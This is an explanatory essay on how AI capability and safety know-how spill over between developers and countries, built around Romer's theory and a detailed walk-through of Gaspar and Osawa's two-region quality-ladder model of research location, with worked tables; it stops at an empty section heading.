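# Local and Global Knowledge Spillovers in AI: How Capability and Safety Know-How Spread Between Developers and Countries

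## What knowledge spillovers are, and what is asked about AI

A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one innovator gets from another's knowledge without fully paying for it. For example, a chemist reads a rival's patent and sees which approach to skip, or an engineer changes employers and brings along ten years' knowledge of what tends to break. Economists study spillovers because they affect how fast economies grow and where the growth happens. If firms learn mostly from others nearby, they have a reason to locate close together, and innovation gathers in a few places. Innovation can spread out when firms learn about as well from those on another continent.

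Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same issue among a small number of companies. A few lead, many others follow, and what the followers learn from the leaders helps determine how long a lead lasts. Knowledge of how to make AI powerful may also spread at a different speed from knowledge of how to make it safe, a complication that growth economists mostly had no reason to consider.

### Why knowledge spills over

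The usual explanation of spillovers rests on two properties of goods, which Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, applied to technology. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A sandwich is both rival and excludable. A design for a new product is nonrival because any number of factories can use it at once, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with developing it. Whether it is excludable depends on law and technology. An owner can protect program code by copyright or encryption, for instance, but some knowledge usually gets out despite such protection. Romer treats spillovers as this "incomplete excludability".

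Because knowledge is nonrival, doubling every input can more than double output, which Romer illustrated with disk drives. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output with no further design work. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would have tripled the total storage it sells. In symbols, if output F depends on nonrival knowledge A and rival inputs X, then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), and so F(2A, 2X) is more than 2F(A, X) whenever better knowledge raises output.

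A firm in this position cannot sell at the cost of making one more drive, because it would cover the factory and wages but have nothing left to pay for the design. It has to charge more than that for a while, which requires keeping rivals out at least partly. Without any exclusion, private firms would have no reason to pay for research, but perfect exclusion would prevent anyone else from learning from it.

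A trained AI model fits this description well. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in a file. Producing the file can take an enormous amount of computing, but copying it takes very little, and thousands of servers can run it at the same time. Most leading developers keep the file on machines they control and sell only the model's answers. This is exclusion by technology, but it is partial, because some knowledge still gets out through the answers, published papers and departing staff.

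### Tacit and codified, local and global

Romer contrasted a design, which can be copied like a file, with the ability to add, which is tied to a particular human body and costs as much to teach to the second person as to the first. Economists call knowledge *codified* when somebody has written it down so that strangers can use it, and *tacit* when people learn it by doing the work alongside someone more experienced. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes tacit knowledge as skill and insight that people struggle to put into words. Experts' time limits how quickly tacit knowledge spreads. It also limits codified knowledge to some extent, because instructions are never complete and readers need some experience to fill the gaps.

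The technical report that accompanies a new language model is codified knowledge. It covers the model's design, some details of the training data, and the results. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that hosts openly available models, lists what such reports leave out, such as 2 a.m. debugging, sudden spikes in the training loss (the measure of a model's prediction error), and a subtle bug in the code that splits a model across chips. An engineer who has dealt with a few loss spikes has tacit knowledge of which causes to check first. The playbook is also an attempt to write such knowledge down, so what is tacit can become codified. Written accounts will probably lag behind practice, because leading developers have little reason to publish their most recent mistakes.

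Tacit knowledge can belong to a team as well as to an individual. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), on researchers moving between AI companies, points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-lasting teams. A company that hires away one researcher therefore probably gains only part of what the old team knew, and the old team may lose more than that researcher's share of the knowledge.

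A spillover is *local* when it comes from one's own region and *global* when it comes from elsewhere. If a researcher leaves one San Francisco AI company for another, the spillover is local. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek posts an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, a programmer in São Paulo can get it as soon as one in Hangzhou can, and the spillover to São Paulo is global. Gaspar and Osawa (2025), in *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography*, represent the balance between the two by the local weight b, the share of useful spillovers that comes from one's own region.

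Studies of patent citations from the 1990s, which Gaspar and Osawa review, found that knowledge flows fade quickly with distance, especially when the knowledge is tacit. Later work found that knowledge can travel further. Basic internet access increased citations between distant places, inventors who migrated took their knowledge with them, and Japanese multinationals in the United States sent knowledge in both directions. Gaspar and Osawa conclude that the economy is moving towards global spillovers. Baldwin and Martin's older survey, *Agglomeration and regional growth*, is more cautious. It describes spillovers as "neither global nor entirely localized", and even research that found them becoming more global over time found that their benefits still declined with distance.

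The cautious reading seems safer to apply to AI. All this evidence is indirect, as Gaspar and Osawa acknowledge, and patent citations in particular cover only knowledge that leaves a written record, which excludes a remark over dinner about why a training run failed.

Tacit knowledge is often local, but the two terms are not interchangeable. A researcher who emigrates takes tacit knowledge abroad, and a company's internal documentation is codified knowledge that may never leave the company. Gaspar and Osawa report that incremental, hands-on improvements tend to stay local while major breakthroughs spread more widely, because inventors usually publish or patent them. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, spread this way through an openly available 2017 paper. But inventors can choose not to publish, and a breakthrough they keep secret may spread no faster than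 an incremental improvement.

### Access and adoption

A follower can have a piece of knowledge (*access*) and still be unable to put it to use (*adoption*). In AI, the clearest obstacle to adoption is a lack of computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Engineers at a smaller company may read about a new training method on the day it appears, but to adopt it they must run experiments, adjust it to their own model and pay for a full training run. All of this requires chips, which are rival goods because one company's use of a chip leaves less computing power for others.

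Doing research gives a firm new results and also helps its staff understand other people's results. A company that stopped doing research to rely on its rivals' discoveries would therefore gradually lose the ability to use them. Businesses that only use AI also depend on what their staff know. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that using AI well requires knowledge of an organisation's workflows, its data and its users' incentives, which firms rarely write down. Even technically skilled AI workers may struggle to apply what they know at a new employer.

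Developers who have the means to adopt know-how may still lack a motive, and this matters more for safety. A developer can download a published test for dangerous behaviour and have enough computing power to run it, but not do so because the test takes time and no customer has asked for it. An economist who measured only access would count this as a complete spillover, even though the developer's model had not changed.

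### The quality ladder

To predict where innovation will gather, economists need a model of how one innovation leads to the next. In a *quality ladder*, each innovation raises a product one step in quality and displaces the previous leader. *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) describes an economy with many products, each on its own ladder, with obsolete versions on the rungs below and undiscovered ones above. Entrepreneurs pay for research to reach the next rung. Success depends partly on luck, but more research makes it more likely in any given month. The winner takes the whole market by setting a price just low enough that the previous leader cannot profitably compete with the better product. The winner's profits end when someone else reaches the next rung.

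The spillover lets a newcomer start from what others have already achieved. When one project succeeds, researchers elsewhere can stop working on the same improvement and start on the next one. Grossman and Helpman assume that these researchers learn useful science and engineering just from observing the success. A patent or secrecy protects the leader's sales, but rivals can still try to develop something better.

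In the basic model, leaders keep being overtaken because outsiders gain more from reaching the next rung. If each rung is 25% better than the last, a leader one rung ahead can charge about 25% more than production costs, and so keeps a fifth of customers' spending as profit. Climbing a second rung would raise that share to 36%, a gain of 16 percentage points, while an outsider who reached that rung first would go from nothing to 20%. Since leaders in this model also have no cost advantage in research, they do none. That is plainly wrong as a description of AI, where the leading companies spend heavily on their own next models. Grossman and Helpman note that past success might make the next step cheaper for a leader, which would change the outcome.

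Firms on the ladder can also do too much or too little research. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes two opposing forces. An innovation remains useful after its inventor has lost the market, because the next one builds on it, so the inventor collects too little of the benefit and firms do too little research. But part of the winner's profit is taken from the firm it displaces, which can make research profitable even when the improvement is slight. In Grossman and Helpman's version, firms do too much research when each improvement is very small or very large, and too little at some sizes in between. That calculation leaves out any harm a better product might do to bystanders.

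The idea took shape in the late 1980s. In a 1987 version by Paul Segerstrom and coauthors, the whole economy improved one product at a time, in turn. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, a single success improved every product at once. The two shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for it. In Grossman and Helpman's 1991 article, the races to improve each product took place at the same time.

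The models included countries almost from the start, and a fuller treatment of geography came later. In Grossman and Helpman's *Quality Ladders and Product Cycles* (1989), entrepreneurs in a rich "North" improved products, while those in a poorer "South" had to spend resources learning to make them. Around 1999, Richard Baldwin, Philippe Martin and Gianmarco Ottaviano combined growth with models in which the location of industry is an outcome. Baldwin and Martin explain that the growth rate is the same wherever firms locate if spillovers are perfectly global, but if spillovers are partly local, firms' locations affect the cost of innovating and therefore the growth rate. Innovation in those models meant new varieties of goods. Gaspar and Osawa instead used a quality ladder, with researchers who can move between two regions and a local weight that can take any value between 0 and 1.

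### Two kinds of know-how, and who has them

In the ladder models, knowledge is one thing that makes products better. For AI, it helps to distinguish two kinds. *Capability know-how* is knowledge of how to make a model do more, or do the same with less computing power. Examples include a better mix of training data and a way to keep a long training run stable. *Safety know-how* is knowledge of how to make a model less likely to cause harm, and of how to test whether it will. Examples include a method for training a model to refuse to help with a weapon, and a test of whether it keeps refusing under pressure. Some work belongs to both kinds, such as training a model to follow instructions more faithfully.

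As of late 2026, the frontier (the highest capability reached anywhere) is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). All three have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, though Google runs much of its AI research from London. Other American companies, including xAI and Meta, also build large models. China has dozens of developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Meituan, a food-delivery company, has also released a competitive model. The United States is ahead, but Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

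So whether AI is concentrated depends on where one looks. Gul argues that a few companies in America and many in China have the ability to build strong AI models. This describes one point in time, while the models discussed above describe change over time. The first question, then, is whether AI innovation tends to concentrate or disperse, among companies and among countries, as knowledge passes between them. The second is whether safety know-how reaches followers as fast as capability know-how does. If it arrives later, or goes unused, followers will be running models as powerful as the leaders' recent ones without the leaders' methods for controlling them.

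## How the two-region quality-ladder model works

In Gaspar and Osawa's model, where researchers choose to live determines whether innovation concentrates in one region or spreads across two. Researchers move to whichever region's wages and prices leave them better off. Wages depend on how often research succeeds, which depends on how many other researchers are nearby, so each move changes the incentives for the next one. The model is easiest to follow if we first fix where researchers live, work out what they discover and earn, and then let them move.

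### Regions, people and goods

The two regions differ only in how many researchers live in them. Gaspar and Osawa set the total number of researchers to 1, so region 1 has a share z and region 2 has 1−z. Each region also has λ/2 ordinary workers, who never move. These workers keep buying goods, so a region that has lost all its researchers is still a market worth selling to.

People buy a plain good, which workers make at constant cost, and manufactured products, each with its own quality ladder. For each product, they choose the version with the lowest price relative to its quality. Everyone spends the same amount, μ, on manufactured products regardless of income, and starts with enough of the plain good to afford it. This simplifies the algebra because researchers who get a raise spend it on the plain good, so their wages do not affect manufacturers' sales.

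Selling to the other region uses up part of each shipment, so a firm must send τ units for one to arrive. Trade freeness is φ = τ^(1−σ), where σ measures how readily consumers switch between products. Most of the paper's examples use σ = 8. Buyers then have close substitutes at home, so even small trade costs matter a lot. Trade freeness is about 0.51 when a firm must ship 1.1 units for each one delivered, and 0.28 when it must ship 1.2.

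Producers charge σ/(σ−1) times their cost, which is one seventh above cost when σ is 8. In Grossman and Helpman's version of the ladder, a new leader has to keep its price low enough to keep the old one out. In this model, the old leader leaves the market and would have to pay to come back, so the new one can charge the full monopoly price. The markup is the same at every quality, and a better product earns more because people buy more of it.

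### The race to the next rung

Outside firms compete to make the next improvement to each product, and together they hire α researchers per product. A region with z researchers therefore has z/α products, and its manufacturing is proportional to its number of researchers. Existing leaders do no research, as in Grossman and Helpman's basic model.

Success arrives at random, at a rate Φ that can differ between the regions. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years. The winner's product moves to a new frontier, which is δ times the highest quality previously reached in either region. If δ is 1.3 and the frontier is at 10, a winning product that was at 4 jumps to 13, and the quality of every other product stays the same. The winning product's relative quality (its quality divided by the frontier's) rises from 0.4 to 1, while that of the product previously at the frontier falls from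 1 to 0.77.

This is already a complete global spillover, because an innovator in region 2 builds on the best product in region 1 without delay or loss. So the local weight b, which the model introduces separately, affects how often researchers succeed but not how far up the quality ladder a success takes them.

Other quality-ladder models make it harder for followers to overtake the leader. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2015), in *The Schumpeterian Growth Paradigm*, review a "step-by-step" version in which a firm that is behind must catch up with the leader before it can overtake. The reasoning is that innovators gain tacit knowledge that rivals cannot duplicate without doing their own research. A firm three rungs behind would need three successes to draw level, whereas a firm in Gaspar and Osawa's model needs only one to pass all the others.

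The successful entrepreneur immediately sells the patent to a new production firm and leaves. The price equals the profit that the new leader earns at that moment, which is the patent prize. Anyone can enter the race, so entry continues until the expected prize just covers the wage bill:

Φ × profit = α × wage.

If the success rate is 0.5, the prize is 12 and each product takes 3 researchers, each researcher earns 2. Free entry passes the whole expected prize on to the researchers, so whatever raises the success rate in a region also raises wages there.

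The usual model in this tradition, as Aghion and colleagues set it out, has a similar condition, but it lets people choose between research and factory work, so a larger prize draws more of them into research and speeds up growth. In the two-region model, workers cannot become researchers and the total number of researchers is fixed. For a given step size δ and overall strength of spillovers, any difference in growth therefore comes from where the researchers are.

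### The local weight

Three things determine the success rate. One is complexity, because products get harder to improve as the frontier rises. This exactly cancels the benefit of having more knowledge to draw on, so success does not become steadily easier or harder over time. There is also a catch-up factor, which raises the success rate in a region whose products are behind on average and equals 1 when the regions are level. The third is spillovers, which Gaspar and Osawa write as

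Fᵢ = γ[b zᵢ + (1−b) zⱼ].

Here i is the region where the research takes place, j is the other region, and γ sets the overall strength of spillovers. When the regions' products are equally good on average, the success rate is Φᵢ = āFᵢ/δ, where ā is average relative quality.

Suppose 80% of researchers are in region 1 and γ = 1. With b = 0.7, spillovers are 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 in region 1 and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 in region 2, so research succeeds more often in the large region. With b = 0.3 the two values swap, and research succeeds more often in the small region. With b = 0.5 both regions get 0.5 however the researchers are divided. The two values always add up to γ, so when a researcher moves, one region's success rate rises by as much as the other's falls, for a given level of relative quality.

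Gaspar and Osawa define b as local spillovers divided by total spillovers, but in their formula it is a weight on each researcher. It equals the local share only when researchers are split evenly between the regions. In the example with b = 0.7, the large region gets 0.56 of its 0.62 in spillovers, or 90%, from its own researchers, while the small region gets only 37% locally. A small country can therefore take most of its ideas from abroad even though each local researcher contributes more to it than each foreign one. This makes b hard to estimate from data. A study finding that a country's inventors mostly build on foreign work would not show that b is below one half there unless it also accounted for how much foreign work there is.

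Values of b below one half are also stranger than the phrase "global spillovers dominate" suggests, because they imply that a foreign researcher contributes more than a local one. An older model, *Global Income Divergence, Trade and Industrialisation* (Baldwin, Martin and Ottaviano, 1998), does not allow this. It counts home knowledge at full value and foreign knowledge at a fraction between 0 and 1. That fraction equals (1−b)/b, so it is 0 at b = 1, where knowledge never crosses the border, and 1 at b = 0.5, where knowledge crosses without loss. At b = 0.7, a foreign researcher contributes 43% as much as a local one, and at b = 0.3, which is outside the older model's range, 2.3 times as much.

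For that to happen, distance would have to be an advantage, and better communication alone cannot explain why it would be. In an earlier version of the model, *Innovation through intra and inter-regional interaction in economic geography*, Gaspar and Osawa (2022) explained it by congestion, because beyond some point more researchers in one place get in the way of innovation there. The newer paper adds that a leading region may rely too much on gradual improvements to older technologies, which leaves room for a breakthrough elsewhere. Both versions also assume that each region has its own set of ideas, so people from the other region may have more new ideas to offer.

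These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thinner than the evidence that knowledge spreads. The studies of patent citations and migrating inventors that Gaspar and Osawa review support b falling towards one half. To support a value below one half, researchers would need to find that crowding makes innovation less likely, or that foreign ideas are worth more than local ones.

### Fast learning and slow migration

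Gaspar and Osawa assume that product quality adjusts much faster than people move. They can therefore hold the division of researchers fixed until average quality in each region settles, then let some researchers move, after which quality settles again. Older models of industrial location similarly assume that markets adjust much faster than people migrate. The assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it would be a poor approximation if researchers moved about as fast as their knowledge spread.

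While the researchers stay put, two forces act on a region's average relative quality. Each success lifts one product to the frontier, and growth of the frontier pushes every other product down relative to it. If g is the growth rate of the frontier, these two forces alone would give

rate of change of āᵢ = Φᵢ(1−āᵢ) − gāᵢ.

The average then settles at Φᵢ/(Φᵢ+g). Suppose the frontier grows at 0.1 a year and products improve at a rate of 0.3 in region 1 and 0.1 in region 2. Average relative quality would settle at 0.75 in region 1 and 0.5 in region 2. The region that innovates more often would have better products for as long as that lead lasted.

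Gaspar and Osawa remove that difference by adding a third term to the equation, −½(Φᵢ−Φⱼ)(1−āᵢ), which they describe as knowledge diffusion and congestion. The term replaces each region's own success rate with the average of the two. In the example, both regions now have an effective rate of 0.2 and settle at 0.2/(0.2+0.1), or 0.67. Gaspar and Osawa prove that the ratio between the two averages moves to 1 from any starting point except the extremes of 0 and 1. But they chose the term to have that effect, so the equality is an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

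The term raises the slower region from 0.5 to 0.67, but it also lowers the faster one from 0.75 to 0.67. Diffusion normally wouldn't lower the faster region, because knowledge is nonrival and a region should be able to share it without losing it. The word "congestion" is presumably meant to account for the loss, although the term does not come from any decision that firms or researchers make in the model. Once the regions are level, the catch-up factor in the success rate equals 1 and has no effect.

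Models without this term can produce lasting gaps. In *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, Howitt modeled many countries and found that technology transfer brings all those that do research to the same long-run growth rate, while those that do none stagnate. A change that would raise a research-performing country's growth rate in the standard theory instead permanently raises its productivity relative to the others.

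Gaspar and Osawa call their term "admittedly a simplifying mechanism" and suggest that future work let differences in quality arise on their own. They use it because it isolates the effect of where researchers live. The 2022 version did this more bluntly, by assuming that both regions had access to the higher of their two knowledge levels, and did not model changes in quality. The newer version models those changes but reaches the same result.

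The regions still differ in how many products they have. With 80% of the researchers, region 1 has four times as many products as region 2 and so four times the total knowledge, but the average product is equally good in both. The model can therefore predict which region will have more innovators, but not how far one region's products will lag behind the other's, because that gap is zero by assumption.

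### How location affects growth

The frontier's growth rate is the number of successes per unit of time, over all products in both regions, multiplied by ln δ, the logarithm of the step size. Combining this with the settled level of quality gives Gaspar and Osawa's Theorem 1. The formulas are shorter with two abbreviations:

X = b(1−2z)² + 2z(1−z), and ω = ln δ/(αδ).

X is the average spillover across researchers when γ = 1. In the earlier example with b = 0.7, 80% of researchers had spillovers of 0.62 and 20% had 0.38, so X is 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.572. X equals b if everyone lives in one region, and 0.5 for any b if people are evenly split between the two. The other abbreviation, ω, combines the size of each step with the number of researchers that each product needs. It is about 0.2 when δ is 1.3 and α is 1.

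With γ = 1, the theorem becomes

average relative quality ā = 1/(1+2ωX), and frontier growth g = ωX/(1+2ωX).

A larger γ would multiply growth and leave relative quality unchanged. With ω = 0.2, the formulas give these values:

| Share of researchers in region 1 | Growth, b = 0.7 | Relative quality, b = 0.7 | Growth, b = 0.3 | Relative quality, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 0.833 |
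| 80% | 0.093 | 0.814 | 0.073 | 0.854 |
| 100% | 0.109 | 0.781 | 0.054 | 0.893 |

The time unit for the growth rates is arbitrary, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. Moving from an even split to full concentration makes the frontier grow 31% faster when local spillovers dominate and 36% more slowly when global spillovers dominate. Growth slows in the second case because no researchers are left in the other region to learn from. At b = 0.5, growth is 0.083 in every row, in line with Baldwin and Martin's result for perfectly global spillovers.

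Average relative quality falls as growth rises, because a faster frontier leaves products further behind between improvements. With γ = 1, ā = 1 − 2g. The model also gives the full distribution of relative quality, in which most products are fairly close to the frontier and a tail of products have gone a long time without improvement. The share of products with less than half the frontier's quality is about 8% when average relative quality is 0.781, about 3% when it is 0.833, and 0.3% when it is 0.893.

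Lower relative quality leaves consumers worse off only briefly. Suppose two economies with b = 0.7 have the same frontier today, but one splits its researchers evenly between the regions and the other has them all in one region. The average product is better at first in the evenly split economy, at 0.833 of the frontier against 0.781. But the concentrated economy's frontier grows faster, and its average product overtakes the other's after about 2.5 units of time.

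The published algebra contains two inconsistencies. Deriving relative quality from the paper's success rate gives ln δ/α where the theorem has ln δ/(αδ), so the theorem seems to include an extra δ. Removing it would lower the figures slightly. With δ = 1.3, the highest growth rate in the table would be 0.103 instead of 0.109. The paper also gives a growth formula equivalent to ωX/(1+X), which disagrees with the theorem and would put growth at 0.067 for an even split. Growth rises with X in every version, so all of them rank the cases in the same order.

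### What makes researchers move

Researchers compare what they would earn and pay in each region. Once quality has settled, the wage in region i is

wᵢ = (μ/σ) × Fᵢ × market term.

The market term measures how much a firm in that region can sell. It divides the customers in each region by the competition for them, counts customers in the other region at a discount of φ, and adds the results.

In an example with λ = 2 and φ = 0.5, 80% of researchers are in region 1. That region has 1.8 customers (1 worker and 0.8 researchers) and competition of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, a ratio of 2. Region 2 has 1.2 customers and competition of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6, also a ratio of 2. A firm in either region therefore has a market term of 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The large region has more customers but also more competitors, and at these values the two effects cancel exactly, so wages differ between the regions only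 because of spillovers.

With b = 0.7 and σ = 8, researchers earn 0.233μ in region 1, 63% more than the 0.143μ they earn in region 2. With b = 0.3, the wages swap. Researchers also care about prices, which are lower in region 1 because more products are made there and reach local buyers without trade costs. These lower prices are worth about 0.058μ to each researcher.

With b = 0.7, a researcher is better off in region 1, the larger region, by 0.148μ once wages and prices are both counted, and researchers keep moving there. With b = 0.3, the higher wage in region 2 outweighs its higher prices by 0.032μ, and researchers start to leave region 1. With b = 0.5, wages are equal, and lower prices alone attract researchers to region 1. So at this level of trade freeness, knowledge that crosses borders perfectly is not enough to make researchers leave the larger region.

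These wage differences depend heavily on how the model values a patent. Aghion and colleagues describe the usual approach, in which a buyer expects another innovator to take over the market eventually. The value of an innovation is its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the displacement rate. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of 100 a year is worth 2,000 if it lasts forever, but 400 if the displacement rate is 20% a year.

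Gaspar and Osawa instead set the prize equal to the current profit and argue that nothing is lost. The two methods do give the same answer if one chooses the unit of time so that the discount rate and the displacement rate add up to 1. But this choice works for only one success rate at a time, because a winner loses the market sooner in a region where research succeeds more often. The model has two success rates whenever the regions have different spillovers.

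The correction could be large. Suppose success arrives at rates of 0.62 and 0.38 a year in the two regions, profits are equal and the interest rate is 5%. With forward-looking buyers, the 63% wage advantage would shrink to about 5%, because holding the lead for less time would offset most of the benefit of winning more often. Spillovers would still pull researchers in the same direction, but they might have much less influence on where researchers live than the model implies. Gaspar and Osawa list forward-looking behaviour among the things to add.

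In the model, researchers move gradually towards the better region, and faster when the difference is larger. Average relative quality is the same in both regions, so it does not affect the comparison. Frontier growth does not affect it either, but changes as a side effect when researchers move for better pay and lower prices. Migration stops when the two regions are equally attractive or when every researcher lives in the better one.

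## When the model predicts concentration and when dispersal

In Gaspar and Osawa's model, researchers stop moving when neither region is better to live in, but this balance doesn't always last. Suppose researchers are split evenly between the two regions, and a few then move from region 2 to region 1, perhaps to be near family. The even split is *stable* if their arrival makes region 1 the worse place to live, because researchers then move back. It is unstable if their arrival makes region 1 the better place, because others then follow, even though nobody had a financial reason to leave the even split.

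Full concentration is stable if any single researcher who moved away would be worse off. An uneven split, such as 70% and 30%, is stable if both regions are equally attractive and one more arrival would make the larger region less attractive.

### Four forces on an even split

Market size and cost of living pull researchers together. Researchers who move to region 1 spend their money there, and local firms can sell to them without trade costs, so those firms earn more and research pays better. The newcomers' products also lower local prices. Competition pushes researchers apart, because the new products share region 1's customers with the existing ones. Spillovers pull researchers together if b is above one half and push them apart if it is below.

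Gaspar and Osawa combine these forces in one condition. The even split is stable if

γ(σ−1)[2b(λ+1)(1+φ)² − (2λ+3)φ² − 2λ − 1] + 2σ(1−φ²) < 0.

The forces are hard to see in this form. Dividing by (σ−1)(1+φ)² separates them:

γ(λ+1)(2b−1) + γT + 2σT/(σ−1) − γ(λ+1)T² < 0.

Here T = (1−φ)/(1+φ) measures trade barriers, from 1 with no trade to 0 with free trade. The terms represent, in order, spillovers, market size, cost of living and competition. Positive terms pull researchers together and negative ones push them apart.

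In most of their simulations of freer trade, Gaspar and Osawa use λ = 2, σ = 8 and γ = 0.9. The condition then becomes 2.7(2b−1) + 3.19T − 2.7T² < 0. With b = 0.33, the forces are:

| Trade freeness φ | Spillovers | Market size | Cost of living | Competition | Total | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 | +0.74 | +1.87 | −1.81 | −0.12 | stable |
| 0.25 | −0.92 | +0.54 | +1.37 | −0.97 | +0.02 | unstable |
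| 0.50 | −0.92 | +0.30 | +0.76 | −0.30 | −0.16 | stable |
| 1.00 | −0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.92 | stable |

The even split is unstable only in a narrow range, when φ is between about 0.19 and 0.33. For each unit delivered, firms must ship 1.27 units at the lower limit and 1.17 at the upper.

With b = 0.55, spillovers contribute +0.27 instead of −0.92, which makes the total positive at every level of trade freeness, so the even split is never stable. If the model also includes ordinary workers, with λ = 4 and b still at 0.55, the even split is stable when φ is below about 0.09, meaning that firms must ship at least 1.4 units to deliver one. This is because the workers' spending stays in a region even when few researchers live there, and a local firm gets most of that spending as long as imports are expensive.

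With completely free trade, T is 0 and three of the forces disappear, because a firm can sell equally well from either region and prices are the same in both. In Gaspar and Osawa's original form, the left side of the condition reduces to 4γ(σ−1)(λ+1)(2b−1), which has the same sign as 2b−1. So whatever the values of λ, σ and γ, the even split is stable when b is below one half, and researchers concentrate when b is above it.

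At any positive trade cost, the dividing line is below or above one half, depending on whether competition outweighs the two forces that pull researchers together. With λ = 2, σ = 8 and γ = 0.9, competition never outweighs them, so researchers concentrate at b = 0.5 whenever there is a trade cost, even though knowledge crosses the border without loss.

### Concentration that rises and then falls

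The table for b = 0.33 also shows why concentration can rise and then fall as trade gets freer. When barriers are high, competition is strong enough to keep researchers apart. Competition depends on the square of T, so as barriers fall it weakens faster than the two forces that pull researchers together, and for a while researchers concentrate. Those two forces also fade as trade costs approach zero, but the spillover term stays at −0.92. Eventually spillovers outweigh them, and researchers spread out again.

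Gaspar and Osawa derive a similar condition for full concentration. With the same values of λ, σ and γ, the two conditions give these ranges of φ:

| Local weight b | Even split is unstable | Full concentration is stable |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.326 | nowhere | nowhere |
| 0.33 | 0.19 to 0.33 | nowhere |
| 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.48 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 to 0.66 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
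| 0.55 | everywhere | above 0.10 |

So a low b does not by itself keep researchers evenly split. At b = 0.45, foreign researchers contribute more than local ones, yet researchers end up unevenly divided until φ reaches about 0.83. Below b = 0.326, spillovers are so global that the even split survives at every level of trade freeness. Researchers can return fully to an even split only if b is between 0.326 and 0.5. Gaspar and Osawa also prove more generally, without relying on their particular formula for spillovers, that freer trade cannot restore an even split if an extra local researcher raises the local success rate at that split.

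Models without knowledge spillovers can produce the same rise and fall. Gaspar and Osawa mention work from the 1990s by Paul Krugman, Anthony Venables and Diego Puga, in which workers do not move between regions and firms buy inputs from each other. Once trade is cheap in those models, firms eventually leave the industrial region because differences in production costs matter more to them than being close to suppliers and customers. Industry spreading out after a period of concentration is therefore not good evidence that b is below one half.

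### Sudden jumps near b = 0.34

Very small differences in b change how researchers return to the even split. At b = 0.33, the larger region's share rises gradually to about 72% and then falls gradually back to 50%. At b = 0.338, Gaspar and Osawa find that the return is abrupt, because the larger region still has well over half the researchers when the even split becomes the only stable outcome. At b = 0.339, every researcher lives in one region for a short range of φ before the abrupt return. At b = 0.35, the economy goes straight from full concentration to an even split.

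At b = 0.35, the outcome also depends on history. For φ between about 0.46 and 0.48, the even split and full concentration are both stable, so two economies with identical trade costs and spillovers could have different geographies. If trade became freer, a concentrated economy would stay concentrated until φ reached about 0.48. If trade then became more costly, researchers would not start to gather until φ fell to about 0.46.

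Gaspar and Osawa point out that such jumps are unusual in economic geography, where the familiar jump goes the other way, from an even split to concentration. These jumps are probably less important than they look on a diagram. The stable outcome changes suddenly, but researchers move towards it at a speed that depends on what they gain. Near b = 0.34 the forces almost cancel. At b = 0.338 and φ = 0.395, just after the jump, a researcher who leaves a region with 80% of the researchers gains about 0.00007μ. In the previous section's example with b = 0.7, moving to the larger region was worth 0.148μ, roughly two thousand times as much. With so little to gain, researchers might take generations to complete the change, and any cost of moving house would stop them. Values of b as close as 0.33 and 0.35 also lead to such different paths that nobody could measure b precisely enough to know whether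 to expect a jump.

The thresholds also depend on the model's assumption that a patent sells for the winner's current profit. If buyers looked ahead instead, the spillover term would shrink to one eleventh of its size (0.05/0.55), assuming a success rate of 0.5 a year, an interest rate of 5%, and patents worth the same as before at an even split. At b = 0.33, the even split would then be unstable for every φ up to about 0.95, instead of only between 0.19 and 0.33. The dividing line under free trade would not move, because the spillover term would keep its sign. So the result about one half is fairly robust, but the prediction that researchers disperse at moderate trade costs is not.

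### When freer trade also spreads knowledge

So far, φ has applied only to goods, and a change in trade costs has not changed b. But traders and multinational firms also carry knowledge, so freer trade may strengthen global spillovers. Gaspar and Osawa examine this in a variant where a local researcher still contributes b, but a foreign one contributes φ(1−b) instead of 1−b.

At b = 0.2, a foreign researcher in this variant contributes more than a local one only when φ is above 0.25. Below that, spillovers pull researchers together, and when there is very little trade, this pull is strong enough to cancel the advantage of having few competitors. If a region has half as many researchers, its firms face half as many rivals for the local workers' spending, but its research also succeeds half as often because its researchers learn almost nothing from abroad. Researchers are therefore concentrated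 when there is very little trade. As φ rises, researchers in the smaller region learn more from the larger one, until researchers spread out and stay spread out at higher φ. Gaspar and Osawa find that this shift is abrupt when λ is 2 and smooth when λ is 4.

The two versions differ most when trade barriers are high. In that case, for a low enough b, the original predicts dispersal and the variant predicts concentration. Both predict dispersal once trade is nearly free. The variant also changes how much knowledge there is to share. The weights on local and foreign researchers always add to 1 in the original, but they add to b + φ(1−b) in the variant, so freer trade speeds up innovation even if nobody moves.

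### Growth under free enough trade

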